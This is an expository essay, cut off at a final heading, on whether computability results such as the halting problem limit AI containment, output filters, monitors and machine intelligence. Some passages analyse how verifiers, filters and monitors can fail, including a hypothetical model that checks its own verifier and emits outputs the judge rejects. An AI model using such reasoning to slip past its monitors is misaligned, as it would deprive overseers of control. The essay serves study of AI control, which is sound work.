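*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee that a machine far more intelligent than people will stay contained. The paper describes a hypothetical program called Harm, which always halts and correctly determines whether running any program $R$ on any input $D$ would harm humans. A control program would then allow $R$ to run on $D$ only if Harm determined that it would not harm humans.

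The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine $T$ and an input $I$, simulates $T$ on $I$, and then carries out a harmful action. The simulation has no effect on the outside world, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if $T$ halts on $I$. If Harm gave the correct answer for HaltHarm on every $T$ and $I$, it would solve the halting problem.

This proof is correct for arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, that it can receive any input a universal machine can process, and that its programming language contains a harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

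The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers want guarantees about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The point about particular programs doesn't fully answer the argument, because the halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed universal machine with unlimited inputs. CSER also challenges the assumption directly by arguing that designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines.

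The assumption is also too weak for the conclusion. The reduction needs inputs that make the system simulate $T$ and then cause harm if $T$ halts, and the ability to simulate every program doesn't guarantee that such inputs exist. For example, a service that runs any program in isolation but can only display the result as a number between 0 and 9 can simulate a universal machine, but it has no way to carry out the harmful operation.

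Another gap is that real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory, so a larger computer could in principle determine whether HaltHarm ever reaches its harmful action. Doing this by brute force may still be impossible in practice, but a faster method might exist. The halting problem therefore doesn't show that prediction is infeasible on finite machines. Showing that would take a separate argument about how much computation prediction requires.

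Alfonseca and colleagues respond to the idea of restricting programs by saying that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use Turing-complete languages and take the state of the world as input. This is a reasonable doubt about current methods. But researchers have verified an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about other particular programs.

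They also state Rice's theorem too broadly, applying it to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, and infer that it may be impossible to decide whether a machine is superintelligent. The theorem covers only properties of what a program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, generalises many of their techniques but finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. It may therefore be possible to decide whether a machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

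### Building systems that must halt

Melo and colleagues prove that no verifier can determine, for every model, whether a fixed judge would approve all of that model's outputs. Informally, they imagine a model that runs the verifier on its own code. If the verifier approves the model, the model returns an output that the judge rejects, and if the verifier rejects the model, the model returns only outputs that the judge approves.

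They anticipate the objection that real computers are finite. The hostile model contains the verifier, so it needs at least as much memory as the verifier does. A larger computer could check that model, but another system of the larger size could contain the larger verifier, and so on. So no finite verifier can handle systems of every size, but the argument doesn't rule out using a large computer to check a particular small system.

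One proposal is to build systems from components that provably halt, combined only in ways that preserve this property, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models. For example, a chain of ten components that each take at most a second finishes within ten seconds. An agent that runs in a loop could have a step counter or a final state that it must reach and cannot leave. Under this proposal, the limit should also be practical, such as $2^{80}$ steps rather than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

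Combining components preserves halting but may not preserve safety. Franco and Gershenson state that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, one controller may open only the first of two valves and another only the second. Opening either valve alone is harmless, but opening both could make a tank overflow.

The main benefit of guaranteed halting is that a judge can examine a finished output before anyone receives it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a standard reply that the judge accepts. Melo and colleagues point out that this method guarantees approved outputs without a search through $2^L$ inputs, though the judge must run every time. The method requires that the judge always halt and that an acceptable reply exist for every input.

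They also claim that ensuring halting makes other non-trivial properties decidable. This is true for properties that involve only finitely many inputs, but the program $b$ above always halts and still leads to an undecidable question about infinitely many inputs.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned. The check may show that the system fails, and someone still has to define the judge. They add that a judge that evaluates only single outputs of a language model guarantees nothing about an agent that calls the model repeatedly. An agent can also cause harm before it halts, so judging only its final answer may be too late to prevent that harm.

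### Is predicting an agent equivalent to the halting problem?

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) claim in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that predicting whether an agent will perform a sensitive action on an arbitrary input is "mathematically equivalent to the Halting Problem". Their proof uses an agent instructed to simulate a Turing machine $M$ on an input $w$ and to delete the computer's files if and only if $M$ halts. A verifier that could predict whether each such agent will delete the files would solve the halting problem.

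The claim is true for an ideal agent with unlimited memory that follows its instructions without error. The converse also holds if we can simulate the agent and its surroundings. We write a program that runs this simulation and stops when the agent performs the action, then ask whether the program halts.

Deployed agents don't fit this description. Their memory is finite, and the software usually limits how long they run. A language model that tried to simulate $M$ by writing out millions of steps would probably also make a mistake. Agents can still be hard to predict, but for these reasons the difficulty doesn't follow from the halting problem.

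Shi and colleagues then conclude that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance. This doesn't follow, even for ideal agents. Undecidability means that no procedure can judge every agent correctly, but developers can still estimate how often a particular agent performs an action by running it on a sample of tasks.

They also conclude that fixed permissions cannot control agents. In one of their examples, however, an operating system that refuses all requests to delete files prevents the harm whether or not $M$ halts. Their other example is more convincing. An agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise a meeting or to steal passwords, and the permission is too coarse to separate the two uses. But this problem would remain even if every agent halted within a second.

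### When an exact filter exists

Most deployed models have some kind of filter on their outputs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint from November 2026, characterise when such a filter can be free of errors. They define the parts as follows:

- The model is a computable function $G(u, r)$ that always halts and returns a finite string. Here $u$ is the prompt and $r$ is a seed that determines the random choices.
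- The policy $B$ is the set of forbidden strings.
- The filter $F(u, w)$ is a program that always halts and either blocks or passes the output $w$ to the prompt $u$. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

Their main theorem assumes that the model can produce each finite string from some prompt and seed. Under this assumption, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

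One direction is immediate: if a program decides the policy, the filter can run that program. For the other direction, suppose that $F$ is exact. We can then decide whether any string $w$ is forbidden:

1. Go through all pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order until $G(u, r) = w$. This search always ends because the model can produce every string.
2. Run $F$ on $u$ and $w$.
3. Answer "forbidden" if the filter blocks $w$ and "permitted" if it passes it.

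The search is necessary because an exact filter only has to be right about outputs the model can give to the given prompt.

If the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many possible outputs. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, we could add a list of corrections to it and get a program that decides the policy. So a filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a filter that passes every permitted output also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

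Whether an exact filter exists depends on how the policy defines a forbidden string. A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for them. A policy that forbids exactly the false statements about addition and multiplication of whole numbers is undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the statements involve only addition, the policy is decidable.

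A policy that judges programs only by their actions is also undecidable if it forbids some programs and permits others. Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without ever returning a result, so Amer and colleagues prove a version for sequences of actions. The proof is the usual one, with a program that takes no action while it waits for $a$ to halt.

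Amer and colleagues apply the same argument to messages. If the recipient carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, no program can determine which messages lead to a harmful action. They stress that the result does not cover persuading people, who don't execute instructions this way.

The assumption that the model can produce every string is strong. A softmax model with exact arithmetic and no length limit satisfies it, because every token always has a positive probability. Rounding, top-p sampling and length limits can all make it false. Amer and colleagues note that unlimited memory doesn't guarantee it. However, an exact filter is impossible even if the model can produce only the strings used in the reduction, such as every program of the form "run $a$, then delete the file".

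### Length limits, time limits and observed actions

A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many strings, so a program that stores a complete list of the forbidden ones is an exact filter. With an alphabet of two symbols and a maximum length of 20, the list has at most 2,097,151 entries.

But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the right filter for every length $n$, even though each filter exists. Otherwise we could decide whether any string $w$ is forbidden by measuring its length, producing the filter for that length and running it on $w$.

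Alfonseca and colleagues discuss an example of this. When they wrote, the longest known run of a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts was 47,176,870 steps. About 40 machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that no machine of this size runs longer before halting. We can now decide whether any such machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. A maximum exists for every number of states, but no program can calculate all of them, because such a program could solve the halting problem.

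The theorem therefore doesn't show that a particular model with a length limit lacks an exact filter, or that such a filter must take a lot of computation. It also doesn't show that anyone can build one.

A second exception arises when every program the model writes halts within a number of steps that we can calculate from the program's text. A filter can then run each program on a given input and see whether it performs a harmful action. Requiring a certain format doesn't help if programs in that format can still compute any computable function.

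In the third exception, a monitor replaces the filter. It watches a running program and can stop the program before each action. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. For the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the monitor doesn't have to determine whether the search will succeed. It lets the search continue and stops the program only if the program is about to delete the file. This works if the designers can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop it in time.

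The monitor's advantage over the filter disappears if the forbidden action is delivering a string that violates an undecidable policy. The monitor would then have to determine whether each string is forbidden before delivering it, which is the problem the filter couldn't solve. If the harm comes from a later action by whatever runs the string, a monitor that checks that action can still be exact.

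### No minimum average error

A filter that is wrong about infinitely many strings may still make very few mistakes in practice, because the model may almost never produce those strings. Amer and colleagues show that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error. Suppose outputs come from a fixed probability distribution, and we accept a probability of up to 0.001 of blocking a permitted output. Some finite set of strings has a total probability above 0.999. A filter that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below 0.001.

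The same argument works for any positive error rate and any policy. As with length limits, it proves only that a suitable filter exists. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build the filter from every finite set of strings, because such an algorithm could decide the policy one string at a time.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case we must accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. This is right for a filter and an undecidable policy if every string has a positive probability. If only finitely many strings have positive probability, some filter has an error rate of zero.

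Average error also depends on who is using the system. Amer and colleagues suppose that a use comes from an adversary with probability $\alpha$, and that the adversary obtains a forbidden output with probability $\sigma$, which causes a loss of at least $\lambda$. If no loss is negative, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however small the average error is for other users. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\lambda$ = £1 million, it is at least £100. This bound also holds for decidable policies, so it comes from the filter's mistakes rather than undecidability.

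## Does intelligence need computations that might never halt?

The theorems about filters and verifiers limit what people can establish about an AI system in advance. A more ambitious argument uses computability theory to limit how intelligent the system itself can be. It has three premises:

1. Neural network inference always halts.
2. A system that always halts is not Turing complete.
3. General intelligence requires Turing completeness.

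If all three are true, neural networks cannot be generally intelligent.

Premise 1 holds for a forward pass and for text generation with a token limit, but not for an agent with unlimited memory and no time limit. Premise 2 holds because some Turing machines never halt, and a Turing-complete system must be able to imitate them. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3.

### Why intelligence might require Turing completeness

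One blog post on the computing power of neural networks supports premise 3 by defining general intelligence as the ability to solve a large variety of arbitrary problems. It argues that a system with this ability must be able to carry out arbitrary computations. But the post uses "arbitrary" in two senses. Its definition requires a system to take on problems from almost any field, as a generally intelligent person can, while its conclusion requires the system to be Turing-complete, and so able to carry out computations of any length, including ones that take longer than the age of the universe.

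Another blog post, *Turing Incomplete AI*, calls the lack of Turing completeness "a clear limit to what AI can do". It suggests that language models make logical mistakes partly because deduction proceeds in successive steps and so needs a Turing-complete design. The post compares language models to recurrent networks, which update a memory at each step. It says that a language model writing a book report has to reread the book and its own draft before every word, whereas a person remembers the book.

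But working in successive steps doesn't require Turing completeness. A program that checks a proof line by line takes as many steps as there are lines and then halts. A recurrent network with fixed precision isn't Turing complete either, because its memory has finitely many states. As the post acknowledges, software can store the model's internal representation of the book to avoid rereading it. The post may have identified a weakness in how language models use memory, but Turing completeness doesn't separate them from the recurrent networks people use in practice.

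### A function missing from every list

A stronger case for premise 3 starts from a programming language in which every program halts. Suppose that each program takes a whole number and returns a whole number, and that we can list all the programs in order as $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and so on. We define a new function by

$$g(n) = f_n(n) + 1.$$

To calculate $g(n)$, we find the $n$-th program, run it on $n$ and add 1. This always halts because $f_n$ always halts. But $g$ is not in the list. If it were the $k$-th program, then $g(k)$ would equal $f_k(k)$, whereas by definition it equals $f_k(k) + 1$.

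This proof method is called diagonalisation because $g$ differs from each program at an entry on the diagonal of a table. For example, the list might begin with programs that return 0, $n$ and $n^2$.

| Function | $n = 1$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(n) = 0$ | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2(n) = n$ | 1 | **2** | 3 |
| $f_3(n) = n^2$ | 1 | 4 | **9** |
| $g(n)$ | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The result strengthens the argument because $g$ always halts. An always-halting language therefore excludes some computations that finish on every input, as well as endless loops. Adding $g$ to the language doesn't help, since the enlarged language has a new list and a new missing function.

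A Turing-complete language avoids the contradiction because some of its programs run forever. If $g$ is the $k$-th program in such a language, then calculating $g(k)$ requires running $g$ on $k$, which requires running $g$ on $k$ again, and so on forever. So $g(k)$ has no value that could cause a contradiction. Any language that can express every always-halting computation must also contain programs that never halt, provided that a program can list the language's programs and run them.

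The proof also applies to neural networks. We can number all feedforward networks with floating-point weights, of every size, and fix a convention for inputs that are too long for a given network. No network on the list computes $g$ for every $n$. But for any limit $N$, some network gives the right value of $g$ for every $n$ up to $N$, because a large enough network can store a finite table of answers. That network gives the wrong answer at its own number, so its number must be greater than $N$. Diagonalisation therefore proves that no single network is large enough for all inputs, but it doesn't identify any input that every network gets wrong.

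### What a time limit costs

The missing functions can be far from what people ordinarily need. If a language allows only counted loops, in which the number of repetitions is set before the loop starts, every program in it halts. Such a language can express arithmetic, sorting, searching a finite list and nearly everything else that people compute. It cannot express the Ackermann function $A(m, n)$, which always halts but grows faster than any function that counted loops can compute. $A(2, 3)$ is only 9, but $A(4, 2)$ has 19,729 digits, and $A(4, 3)$ has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

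A simpler way to guarantee halting is to take a Turing-complete language and stop every program after $T$ steps, returning 0 if it hasn't finished. If $T = 10^{30}$, a computer that carries out $10^{18}$ steps per second reaches the limit after about 30,000 years. Every program in the language now halts, so diagonalisation gives a function $g$ that no program in it computes. But the time-limited version of the program for $g$ is still in the list, say as number $k$. It agrees with $g$ wherever calculating $g$ takes at most $10^{30}$ steps. On the input $k$ the calculation takes longer, so the time-limited version returns 0, while the correct answer is 1.

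In practice, the time limit removes only results that nobody would have waited for. A user could double the limit after each time-out, and doing this forever is equivalent to running the program without a limit. A user who eventually gives up could have set a long enough fixed limit at the start. A mathematician looking for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) faces the same choice between continuing and stopping. None is known and the search may be endless, but nobody would call the mathematician unintelligent for stopping.

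### Laptops and brains are finite too

The main reply to premise 3 is that, taken literally, it excludes people. A laptop has finitely many possible states, and so does a brain if standard physical assumptions are right. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes the brain as a system of about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses. If each synapse stored 10 bits, the brain would hold $10^{15}$ bits, or 125 terabytes. The paper also mentions cosmological arguments that limit any observable process to roughly $10^{122}$ bits. Even if the figure for the brain is wrong by a factor of a million, it is still finite, and every computation in a brain ends because people die.

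Brains are noisy, and noise blurs states that are close together, as Maass and Orponen's theorem about recurrent networks shows. This weakens the objection that a brain might have infinitely many states because its voltages and concentrations vary continuously. Defending premise 3 would require a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate.

In an online exchange about transformers, one participant defended a subtler version of the premise, arguing that Turing completeness depends on what a system could do with unlimited resources and no change to its code. A transformer fails this test even with an unlimited context window, because it runs out of distinct positional encodings. Nobody has shown that people fail it. Another participant replied that physical limits make the test irrelevant, since a computer with a long enough tape would collapse into a black hole, and so would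 a large enough brain of normal density. General intelligence doesn't require checking every possible proof of up to $10^{100}$ symbols in one pass, which no network could do.

Physical limits do restrict what people and machines will ever do, as the reply says. But computer scientists call an ordinary programming language Turing complete even though every computer that runs it is finite, because the limit is in the hardware, not the language. The defender can similarly argue that the limits on people come from their bodies, not from how they reason.

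### A person with unlimited paper

Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Someone who can follow a table of rules, read and write symbols, and move to the next or previous sheet can imitate any Turing machine if the paper never runs out. Only the supply of paper limits how much memory they have.

A language model with unlimited storage can do the same, as Qiao and colleagues' agent shows. Because the model applies each rule to a short piece of the tape, it doesn't run out of positional encodings, and its weights stay the same however long the tape becomes. Aaronson asks why, if we allow a person paper to work through a long algorithm, we shouldn't also allow a computer. A fair comparison between people and computers gives both the same kind of help.

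The remaining differences between people and models concern reliability and skill. Over a long calculation, small error rates add up for both, and both can reduce the risk by repeating and checking their work. People also decide for themselves what to write down and how to organise it, whereas the agent in the theorem depends on tools that its designers chose. Experiments are needed to find out how well a model can keep useful notes during a long project. A person's brain also changes while they work, whereas a deployed model's weights usually don't. This may matter a great deal for learning, but it doesn't affect Turing completeness, because a changing brain still has finitely many states.

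The argument therefore fails if we apply the same standard to people and models. Without outside storage, a model always halts, but people aren't Turing complete either, so premise 3 excludes them too. With unlimited storage and time, both people and the model are Turing complete in the idealised sense. The model's computations may then run forever, so premise 1 is false.

Turing completeness is also weak evidence of intelligence. A clerk with an endless supply of paper could follow the few rules of a small universal Turing machine without knowing what the calculation was about.

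### A lookup table that can hold a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses an imaginary machine to ask whether behaviour alone can make something intelligent. He challenges a definition of conversational intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to whatever someone might type. Block's machine meets this standard by looking up every reply in a table prepared in advance.

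Aaronson describes such a table for a conversation between two people, A and B. It lists every possible history of the conversation and what B would do next after each one. To reply, the machine finds the conversation so far and outputs the matching entry. Aaronson allows up to $10^{20}$ bits for the conversation, far more than anyone exchanges before deciding that someone else is conscious. This limit makes the table finite, so even a finite automaton can compute B's replies.

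Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, extends the idea from conversation to everything a body does. In his version, a computer full of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain and communicates with the body by radio. At each moment, the computer does the following:

1. It finds the current signals from the senses in the first column of the open sheet.
2. It sends the body the signals for the muscles that stand next to them in the second column.
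3. It opens the sheet whose number appears in the third column.

The number of the open sheet is the machine's only record of the past. If someone has filled in the sheets correctly, the body behaves exactly as it would with its own brain.

These machines always halt between one response and the next and are not Turing complete. For any test of limited length, such a machine can match any given person, so computability theory can't rule out that an always-halting system will pass such a test. Aaronson draws this conclusion in reply to Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that computers cannot match human mathematicians. Aaronson also doubts that extending the Turing test to conversations of unlimited length makes sense, since people can't hold them.

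### Is the table intelligent?

Block denies that the machine is intelligent, and concludes that intelligence depends on the internal processing that produces behaviour. This processing needn't resemble a human's. In his view, Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms could be as intelligent as people. Pelczar disagrees, arguing that any system with the same inputs and outputs as a brain has the same cognitive properties, whatever happens in between. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

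Someone could also have produced the table by running a compact model of a mind on every possible input and saving the results. The table might then be just an extremely wasteful copy of the original program, and it would be less obvious that only the original was intelligent.

Nobody in this dispute appeals to halting. A compact program that gives the same replies as the table also halts each time, so halting does not distinguish the two.

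### Size and time make the difference

One difference is size. If the table needs at least one bit for each possible history, a table for conversations of 405 bits, or about 80 characters at five bits per character, requires about $10^{122}$ bits, the cosmological limit mentioned above. For conversations of 1,000 bits, or 200 characters, the table would have about $10^{301}$ entries.

Aaronson points out that a critic of AI could coherently claim that every program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If this were true, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain, even though the replies are computable. He sees no compelling evidence for the claim and little hope of proving it, since mathematicians can't yet prove much simpler conjectures about computing time. He also reports the mathematician Gil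 Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find.

Current language models are some evidence against the claim about exponential size. Kimi K2's trillion parameters would take up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits at 16 bits each, and models of this kind can hold coherent conversations thousands of characters long. They might still fail a strict Turing test, but doing this much with so little storage makes it less plausible that the table is close to the best possible design.

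Aaronson argues more generally that the distinction between finite and infinite is too coarse for most questions about intelligence. Complexity theorists instead distinguish polynomial growth, such as $n^2$, from exponential growth, such as $2^n$. At $n = 1{,}000$, $n^2$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

A program can decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols by trying all the possibilities, although no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof of any length. With a two-symbol alphabet and $n = 1{,}000$, this takes about $2^{1000}$ attempts. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked whether a much faster method existed. If a machine needed only about $n$ or $n^2$ steps, he wrote, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. Such a machine would always halt, and it would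 not contradict the undecidability theorem.

Efficient methods can also matter for a single small problem. Suppose we ask whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. A person sees at once that they can't. Aaronson explains that if we translate the question into a logical formula, standard programs for such formulas try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The programs would eventually halt with the right answer, but they have no way to detect the general reason for it. Aaronson sees no proof that a better program couldn't have one.

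### Good predictors must be complex

Computability theory places some limits on intelligent systems. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) studies programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. Each predictor must halt on every input, but it may use as much time, memory and data as it needs. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

Legg uses diagonalisation to show that every predictor $p$ fails on some sequence that a program can generate. Each bit is the opposite of what $p$ predicts from the bits before it:

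$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n).$$

For example, suppose a predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts a repeat of the last bit. The sequence 101010... makes it wrong every time. A better predictor would detect the alternation but fail on some other sequence. Random guessing doesn't solve the problem, because a program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and choose that one.

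The complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The program that defeats $p$ consists of $p$ and a short instruction to reverse its answers, so it is only slightly longer than $p$. Legg concludes that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would have a complexity below $n$, so the predictor would have to learn a sequence that it cannot learn.

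Predictors with this ability exist, and they need only slightly more than $n$ bits. One contains the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that generate endless sequences. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and waits until $h$ of them have produced enough symbols. The wait always ends because $h$ of the programs never stop producing symbols. The predictor then picks one that matches the data so far and outputs that program's next bit. No program can calculate $h$ for every $n$, but for any given $n$ it is a fixed number that someone could build in.

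Legg also proves that beyond some level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor has this ability. Suppose a program searched through all proofs in a given formal system until it found a predictor proven to learn everything of complexity up to $n$. The program would be short, since it needs only some fixed code and the number $n$. If the search succeeded for a large $n$, the program would be a short description of a predictor that can't have one. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems, this limit appears at an $n$ of around 1,000. He infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He also extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, because such agents have to predict their rewards.

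If a program could in principle calculate a person's predictions, these theorems limit that person as well as machines, because the same construction works for both. The required complexity doesn't rule out neural networks either. Their training program may be short, but training on a huge collection of text can produce weights with no short description.

The sequences that need complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the $n$-th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. The predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. After 100 bits, the next prediction would take up to about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps. Computing time is therefore again the obstacle to predicting sequences that a real process could generate.

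### An ideal agent that no program can compute

Legg was responding to a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives every program that reproduces the data so far a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. If the data are 0101, a 10-bit program that continues the alternation gets 32 times the weight of a 15-bit program that switches to zeros. This predictor quickly learns any sequence that a program can generate. Legg's theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't computable.

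Marcus Hutter extended the theory from predictions to actions and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI. In his doctoral thesis under Hutter, Legg (2008) studied such agents, which learn to act optimally in many unknown computable environments. At step $k$, AIXI chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = x_1 \dots x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

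Here $m$ is the last step that counts, $x_i$ is what the agent observes at step $i$, and $r_i$ is the reward included in that observation. The last sum covers all programs $q$ that produce these observations when run on a universal machine $U$ with the agent's actions as input. Each such program is a possible environment, and shorter programs get more weight. The rest of the formula gives the action with the highest expected total reward over all possible future observations, assuming that the agent also makes the best choice at every later step.

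No program can compute AIXI exactly, because that would require determining which programs eventually produce the right observations, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Running the programs for longer improves the estimate, but there is no general way to tell how far off it still is.

Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward. AIXI*tl* first searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that particular programs never overestimate their reward. At each decision, it runs the programs that have such a proof and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

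AIXI*tl* always halts. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any agent within the limits $t$ and $l$ whose claims have a short enough proof, but it takes far more computing time than those agents, on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per decision. For 1,000-bit programs, about two lines of text, that is some $10^{301}$ times the limit $t$ on each program.

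## Do impossibility theorems rule out human-level AI?

The argument from halting was about neural networks, but several other arguments, if sound, would show that no computer program can reach human-level intelligence, or at least none that people could build. Most of them combine a theorem about what no program can do with a premise about people or intelligence. The theorem is usually correct, so the dispute is about the premise.

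### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, such that a program can check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. His example is a statement $G$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove $G$". If $F$ proved $G$, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that $G$ is false. A consistent $F$ therefore does not prove $G$, so $G$ is true.

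The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are therefore not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose a program could prove exactly what a certain mathematician can prove. Its results would make up a formal system $F$. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true, but the program can't prove $G$. So the program doesn't match the mathematician after all.

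This argument assumes the mathematician knows that $F$ is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove this conditional statement too. Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms about whole numbers are consistent. But Lucas needs the same confidence about a system that captures everything a mathematician could ever prove, which might be a program too long for anyone to read. People have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, didn't notice that his axioms were inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

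If a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to a consistent $F$, Gödel's second theorem implies that the mathematician can't prove that $F$ is consistent. If the reasoning is inconsistent, the theorem doesn't apply. In both cases, the mathematician could be equivalent to a program. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, trace the core objection, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, to Turing. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) also names Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried about assuming that human thinking is infallible.

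A person can be in the same position as the program. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. This does not show that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas.

A program also doesn't have to restrict itself to what it can prove. It could accept that $F$ is consistent because decades of use have produced no contradiction, which is why many mathematicians accept it. Like them, it might sometimes be wrong. Turing remarked in 1947 that theorems of this kind don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

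### Accurate, trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, published at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, replaces Lucas's premise with explicit definitions. Its simplest form concerns a system $A$ that receives a program and answers "always halts", "doesn't always halt" or "don't know".

- $A$ is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
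- A group of people trust $A$ if they assume that it is accurate.
- $A$ reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a case, $A$ has some chance above zero of solving it.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three properties. They construct a program, which they call the Gödel program, that receives another program $P$ and a record $T$ of the steps that $A$ took. It works like this:

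1. If $T$ is not a genuine record of $A$ examining $P$, stop.
2. If $A$ did not conclude that $P$ always halts, stop.
3. Otherwise, run $P$ on the pair $(P, T)$ and return something different from its output. (If $P$ doesn't accept such pairs as input, stop.)

If $A$ is accurate, the Gödel program always halts, because it runs $P$ only after $A$ has correctly found that $P$ always halts. But $A$ can't answer "always halts" for the Gödel program itself. Suppose it did, and we gave the Gödel program its own text and the record of $A$'s answer. In step 3 it would run itself on the same input, which would make it run itself again, and so on forever, so $A$'s answer would be wrong. The answer "doesn't always halt" would also be wrong, so an accurate $A$ can't settle the question. People who assume that $A$ is accurate can settle it, because the rest of the proof is short.

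A similar result holds for systems with a time limit. As in Pérez-Acle's argument about fast checkers, a program $R$ can ask $A$ whether $R$ will halt within a billion steps. $R$ stops at once if $A$ answers "no", and otherwise runs forever. An accurate $A$ therefore has to use nearly a billion steps or answer "don't know". People who trust $A$ know immediately that $R$ doesn't halt within a billion steps, because $R$ stops only if $A$ answers "no", and that answer would be correct.

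Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also replace the accuracy requirement with a weaker one, calibration, which allows some wrong answers. If a calibrated system outputs "halts" with probability $p$, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of $p$. They prove that for every calibrated system that always halts, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

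### Is the human held to the same standard?

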